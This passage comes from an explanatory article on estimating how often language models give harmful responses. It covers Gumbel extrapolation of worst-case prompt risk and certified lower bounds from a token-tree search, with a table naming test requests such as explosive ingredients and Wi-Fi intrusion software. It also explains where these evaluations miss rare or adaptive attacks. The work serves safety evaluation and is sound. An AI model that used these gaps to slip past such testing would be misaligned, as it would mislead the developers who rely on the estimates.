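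The Gumbel method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. With 1,000 test prompts, the Gumbel method's average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

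The Gumbel forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A perfect version of step 4 would be too low 63% of the time, because even if the developer knew the exact rate that 1 in n prompts exceeds, at least one of n new prompts would exceed it that often. The Gumbel forecasts therefore lean towards caution, but they are too low more often than the 5% allowed for a 95% upper bound.

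For a 95% bound on the worst of n prompts, the developer would have to extend the line to a share of about 1 in 19.5n. In the example with 10,000 prompts, this raises the forecast from 0.22% to 2.6%, even if the line is exactly right. The bound would also have to allow for uncertainty in the line, which ten points determine poorly. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one response, which is closer to what a developer answering millions of queries needs to know. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no prompt had a high θ.

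A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured θ by repeated sampling and counted any response containing a relevant keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's θ would exceed 50%.

All the forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers never adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past traffic or a small trial release, but acknowledge that real attackers may adjust and people may use models in new ways.

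Even with one fixed distribution, the line can miss a rare type of prompt. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, and in that case the ten highest scores don't reflect them. A set of 90,000 deployment prompts has an 83% chance of containing at least one. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of up to about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to the developer's five million daily queries requires a factor of 5,000.

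The two methods can be combined. Angell and colleagues used weighted estimates of θ for 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so many requests had versions in both groups. Predicting rates for entirely new requests would be a harder test.

### Certified lower bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses to one prompt and add up their probabilities. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The search works as follows:

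1. Start with an empty response and a total of zero.
2. Pick the most promising partial response, using a score that combines its probability with how closely the model's internal activations match a direction associated with harmful output.
3. Extend it with each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
4. If the judge rates an extended response harmful, add its probability to the total and stop exploring that branch. Otherwise, keep it for later steps.

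Suppose the search finds one harmful branch with probability 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁶ and a separate one with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷. The branches don't overlap, so θ must be at least their sum, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. This bound has no error level because it involves no random sampling. A poor score in step 2 lowers the bound but doesn't make it invalid.

Nazeri and colleagues compare their bound with the exact 95% interval from direct sampling, giving each method a budget of 1,000 tokens. The table shows their results with 20 candidate tokens at each step and a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged.

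| Request | Model | Certified lower bound on θ | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for an authorised user | Phi-4 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 28.4% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 5.2% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 11.9% |

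Direct sampling found no failures in any of these tests, and its upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 70 responses. The certified bounds depend heavily on the temperature. At 0.2, where the model nearly always samples its most probable tokens, the bound for the bomb request falls to 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the bound for the authorised user is zero.

The guarantee depends on the judge and the sampling settings. For at least three of the requests, the judge was a search for any of three keywords, which can flag a response that gives no useful help. The method also assumes that a harmful partial response stays harmful however it continues. The published algorithm applies its limit of 10 or 20 candidate tokens to the model's sampling as well as to the search. If the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the bound applies to a model deployed with that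 limit and could be too high for one that samples from its full vocabulary.

A lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer claims that θ is below 10⁻⁷ for the bomb request, the bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ proves the claim wrong for that model, judge and setting. To refute a claim about the overall harm rate, a critic would also need to know how common the prompt is. If the prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 queries, it adds at least 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the overall rate.

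A low lower bound does not establish safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. The lower bound for Phi-4 is 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the true rate could be about that size, or it could be 10%. To get an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ from the same tree, the developer would have to find complete, harmless responses with a total probability of at least 99.99999%. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, a single response of 128 tokens would have a probability of only about 1 in 700,000. Sampling avoids listing the harmless responses by accepting a small error level, but it again requires 30 million clean trials.
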